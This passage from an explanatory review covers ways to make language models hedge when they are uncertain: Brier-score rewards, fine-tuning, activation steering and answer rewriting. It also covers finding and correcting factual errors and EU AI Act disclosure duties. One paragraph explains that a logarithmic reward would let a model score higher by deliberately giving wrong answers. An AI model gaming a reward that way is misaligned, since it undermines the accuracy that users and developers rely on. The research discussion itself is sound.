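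Some of the new answers would puzzle a reader. The model called its own answer "impossible" or "almost impossible" in 54% of cases, because its repeated answers to hard questions rarely agreed. "I don't know" would usually be clearer. The accuracy figures don't reflect this problem, because the researchers counted an answer as correct if it contained the right name, even if the model had called that name impossible. By this measure, accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points, depending on the question set.

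The training data contained no information about which answers were true, and the mix of answers the model gave barely changed. Training mainly changed the link between how consistently the model answered and how it worded its answers. This is good evidence that example replies can determine whether a model hedges, and it fits Kang and colleagues' results with "I don't know" labels. But when the model repeats an error every time, the procedure teaches it to say it is certain of that error.

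### Rewarding accurate confidence

Reinforcement learning normally rewards only a correct final answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state its confidence, q, after answering and changed the reward to:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The squared term is the *Brier score*, a measure that weather forecasters have long used. The table shows the rewards for an answer with a 60% chance of being correct.

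| Stated confidence | Reward if correct | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |

If p is the chance that the answer is correct and q is the confidence the model states, the expected reward is p² − (q − p)². This is highest, at p², when q equals p, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and honestly stating the chance that it is.

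Not every scoring rule has this second property. Suppose the reward used the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. An answer with a 50% chance of being correct and a stated confidence of 50% would earn 0.5 + ln 0.5, or −0.19, on average. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 would earn 0, so the model would do better by giving the wrong answer.

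Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA after removing some of the supporting paragraphs, so many questions lacked the evidence needed to answer them. Calibration error was 0.37 with the ordinary reward and 0.03 with the new one. Accuracy was 63.0% and 62.1%, respectively.

Stated confidence also separated correct answers from incorrect ones better with the new reward, with an AUROC of 0.69 compared with 0.50 for the ordinary reward. A simple probe of the ordinary model had a calibration error of only 0.10, but its AUROC was 0.55.

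On six other sets of questions, training with the ordinary reward raised calibration error from 0.40 to 0.46, while training with the new reward cut it to 0.21. The starting model and the main training method were the same, so the choice of reward probably explains most of the difference. Some of it may come from practice, because the model trained with the new reward also practised writing about its uncertainty, while the other had to state a confidence only when tested.

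The result concerns a number that follows the answer, so the answer itself could still read "Yes, she can take both", and a company could leave the number out of its product. In their survey of research on self-monitoring, Liu and colleagues report that rewarding models for accurate self-assessment has also made their wording more faithful, but they conclude that leading models still largely fail to express their uncertainty faithfully.

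### Changing the wording as the model answers

Another remedy leaves the model's weights unchanged. Ji and colleagues had found a direction in models' activations that corresponds to doubtful wording. By adjusting activations along it during generation, they cut confident hallucinations on short questions by about 30% on average. A cut of that size would reduce 40 confident wrong answers in 100 to about 28. The other 12 could still be wrong, because an error that the model hedges no longer counts as confident. Since the researchers changed the activations directly, the result is strong evidence that the level of activation along this direction contributes to missing hedges. The method needs access to the model's activations, which companies with closed models don't usually give.

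Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, rewrote answers after the model had written them. In the version that worked best, they sampled 20 answers to each question and used the agreement among them as a confidence score. They corrected this score using other questions with known answers, looked up hedges that convey the corrected score, and had another model add them to the answer. The calibration error of the wording fell by 45% to 59%, depending on the question set.

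Yeh and colleagues also report gains of up to 66% in "faithfulness", but they use the word in a different sense. They measure how surprised a reader would be to learn whether the answer was correct, which depends on the truth and not on the model's own consistency. The judges were the same three language models that had rated the hedges in the list. This makes it easier for the rewritten answers to score well, although the researchers did check the judges against human ratings.

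The table shows results for the five remedies. They come from different models and measures, so they can't be used to rank the remedies. In the last two rows, 100 is the level before the remedy.

| Remedy | Measure | Before | After | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MetaFaith* prompt, GPT-4o mini | Faithfulness (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.75 | Control of the prompt |
| Fine-tuning by Eikema and colleagues, OLMo2 13B | Faithfulness (higher is better) | 0.58 | 0.78 | Weights |
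| Reward by Damani and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B | Calibration error | 0.37 | 0.03 | Weights and an answer key |
| Steering by Ji and colleagues | Confident hallucinations | 100 | 70 | Activations |
| Rewriting by Yeh and colleagues, SQuAD 2.0 questions | Calibration error of the wording | 100 | 41 | Repeated answers and an answer key |

The first two "before" figures are for models that had a plain request to hedge.

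### Hedges that no longer match the model

Fixed training data describe a model as it was when researchers sampled its answers. In their 2026 review, Yona and colleagues point out that the right hedge for a fact changes as the model learns or forgets that fact. Suppose the clinic's supplier trained its foundation model to state a certain dose without a hedge, because its answers about the dose always agreed. If the software firm's fine-tuning then disturbed what the model knew about the dose, its answers might start to vary but still carry no hedge. The software firm would have to sample the model again and make new training data after every substantial change.

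Reinforcement learning has less of this problem during training, because each reward depends on the model's current answer. Damani and colleagues suggest that this constant adjustment may be one reason their model did well on unfamiliar questions. Rewriting avoids old labels for individual facts by sampling the current model every time, but generating 20 answers takes far more compute than generating one.

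A model might also learn to hedge without using its own uncertainty. Yona and colleagues give the example of a model that hedges whenever a question contains a rare name. This rule would often work because models tend to answer less consistently about obscure subjects, so good results on new trivia questions don't rule it out. A better test would compare two models that are unsure about different questions, and check whether each model's hedges match its own uncertainty better than they match the other model's. If the clinic's assistant had learned only the rule about rare names, it wouldn't hedge about two common drugs, even if its answers varied widely.

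### The objection that users want decisive answers

Developers may have a commercial reason to leave hedges out. Users often prefer decisive answers and can find a product that hedges constantly tiresome and incompetent. In Kim and colleagues' medical experiment, people who saw first-person hedges made fewer mistakes but were less willing to use the system again.

Yona and colleagues reply that a model can limit its hedges to the doubtful detail, such as one date or one line of code. The clinic's assistant could state plainly what each drug is for and then add, "I'm not sure they're safe together." The proposal also covers only factual questions, so it wouldn't affect creative writing.

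Confining hedges to specific details doesn't guarantee that readers will use them well. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, cues attached to individual words made people agree with an AI more often without helping them find its errors. Human judges preferred answers written with the *MetaFaith* prompts 83% of the time over answers from a model that was simply asked to express uncertainty. This result shows a preference for one way of hedging over another, but it doesn't show that people prefer hedges to plain statements.

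### Teaching a model the facts it got wrong

Better hedging does not correct an error that a model consistently repeats. To correct the error, a developer first has to find it. *Identifying the Achilles' Heel* (2024) describes HalluHunter, a program that writes questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts. It can turn the entry that Napoleon's native language was Corsican into a yes-or-no, multiple-choice or open question. When a model answers wrongly, the program writes more questions about similar subjects and about the kinds of fact the model often gets wrong. Over five further rounds, the median accuracy of nine models on science and technology fell from 65% to 37%.

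In a small follow-up trial, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 13B Chat on the correct answers to 900 questions it had answered wrongly. They mixed in general instructions and trained for one pass through the data. To check that the model had learned more than the wording, they tested the same facts in a different format. For example, if it had trained on a multiple-choice question about Napoleon's native language, the test might ask whether that language was Corsican. Accuracy rose from 35.3% to 68.5%.

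The trial fits Tian and Rizoiu's finding that true statements about the affected facts correct a model's answers, and extends it from planted falsehoods to mistakes the model already made. Nearly a third of the answers were still wrong after training aimed directly at them. Some of the correct ones may have been guesses, since a guess on a yes-or-no question has a 50% chance of being right.

The researchers checked for side effects with 500 unrelated yes-or-no questions. Accuracy was 35.2% before the training and 35.5% after it, which suggests that the gain came from the particular facts and not from practice at answering questions. But HalluHunter normally writes equal numbers of questions with "yes" and "no" as the answer, so random guessing should score about 50%. Something other than missing knowledge must have lowered both scores, perhaps replies in the wrong format. The check could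 therefore easily have missed some damage. The researchers call the experiment preliminary and say that it didn't test reasoning or other general abilities. They also didn't fine-tune any task models from the corrected model.

### Repairing the foundation model, the task model or neither

If a supplier corrects its foundation model, every task model built on it later can benefit. The supplier also knows the training data and can look for the source of a mistake. But fine-tuning may undo some of the corrections, as it undid many of the edits in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. Corrections might last longer if the supplier reinforced them with many varied statements.

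The software firm could instead correct its own task model, during fine-tuning or afterwards. It can concentrate on the facts its users need, and later training won't disturb the correction unless the firm fine-tunes again. But if 50 firms build on the same foundation model, each has to find the error about the two drugs for itself, and the error will remain in the models of those that don't.

Both kinds of repair teach a model facts it doesn't already know, and Gekhman and colleagues found that learning such facts over many passes made a model forget others. HalluHunter's trial used only one pass, which may have limited this forgetting. A developer should therefore test facts outside the corrections as well as the corrections themselves.

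Retrieval is meant to correct the false claim by giving the model a source when it answers. The clinic could add one interaction warning to its database, and every assistant that searches there could use it at once. The nurse could also read the source herself. However, the model has to search, find the right passage and give it more weight than its own claim. Yona and colleagues argue that a model needs a sense of its own uncertainty to decide when to search and how much weight to give the source. They argue that current search agents lack this sense and often search when they don't need to.

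An inherited error is especially hard to catch with a system that searches only when its confidence is low. If the foundation model's answer is always that the drugs are safe together, nothing prompts the assistant to look them up. The clinic could make the assistant search for every question about drugs, though some of those searches would be needless. This would remove the first obstacle but not the other two. The search tools in the Tow Center's test were often wrong about articles that an ordinary Google search could find.

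### Carrying a correction to models already in use

A correction to the foundation model doesn't automatically reach task models that firms have already built. A fully fine-tuned model has its own copy of the weights, which doesn't change when the supplier releases a new version. The firm can repeat its fine-tuning on the corrected model if it still has the data and the supplier has released the weights or offers fine-tuning as a service. It then has to test the new task model from the beginning.

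A shortcut would be to add the supplier's change directly to the task model:

new task model = old task model + (corrected foundation model − old foundation model)

This requires both versions to have the same design, so that their weights match one for one. With a low-rank adapter, the equivalent is to keep the adapter and replace the frozen weights beneath it. Neither method needs the original task data.

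The shortcut should work best if the supplier's correction and the firm's fine-tuning affect separate answers, but they may overlap. Cheng and colleagues found that training layers an edit hadn't touched could still stop the edit from working, because the layers depend on one another. The firm had also trained its adapter to work with the old weights. Neither HalluHunter's trial nor the experiments on edited facts tested the shortcut, so a firm that used it would need to ask the corrected questions again and repeat its ordinary tests. A suitable experiment would correct a known set of errors in a foundation model, use the shortcut to update several existing task models, and compare them with task models that had been fine-tuned again.

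### What suppliers must disclose under EU law

A software firm can only repair or work around weaknesses it knows about. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires suppliers of "general-purpose AI models", its term for foundation models, to inform the firms that build on them. Under Article 53, suppliers must prepare documentation, keep it up to date and make it available to these firms. The documentation must give the firms "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and help them meet their own duties under the Act.

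Annex XII lists the minimum contents. They include:

- the tasks the model is meant for and the kinds of system it can be part of
- the acceptable-use policy, release date and licence
- the model's architecture, number of parameters, and types of input and output
- the technical means needed to build the model into a system
- information about the training, testing and validation data, including their type, their origin and how the supplier selected and prepared them

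The list doesn't include error rates, test results or known false answers. Article 53 requires suppliers to document the results of their evaluations, but in a separate file that the EU's AI Office and national authorities can request. The software firm has no right to request it.

The general requirement about limitations could still cover some factual weaknesses. A supplier that knew its model was unreliable on drug interactions could hardly give a firm a good understanding of the model's limitations without saying so. It's much less clear that it would have to disclose one wrong answer about one pair of drugs. The duty to keep documents up to date might require the supplier to describe a newly discovered weakness in the next version, but the article doesn't expressly require it to alert firms that have already built a product. The article also allows suppliers to protect trade secrets.

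The duty to inform other firms has a wide exception for open models. It doesn't apply if the supplier releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes its weights, architecture and information about its use, unless the Act classes the model as posing systemic risk. Many firms fine-tune open models because they can get the weights. If the clinic's software firm had chosen one, it might receive no documentation of the model's limitations and would then have to find the error about the two drugs through its own tests.
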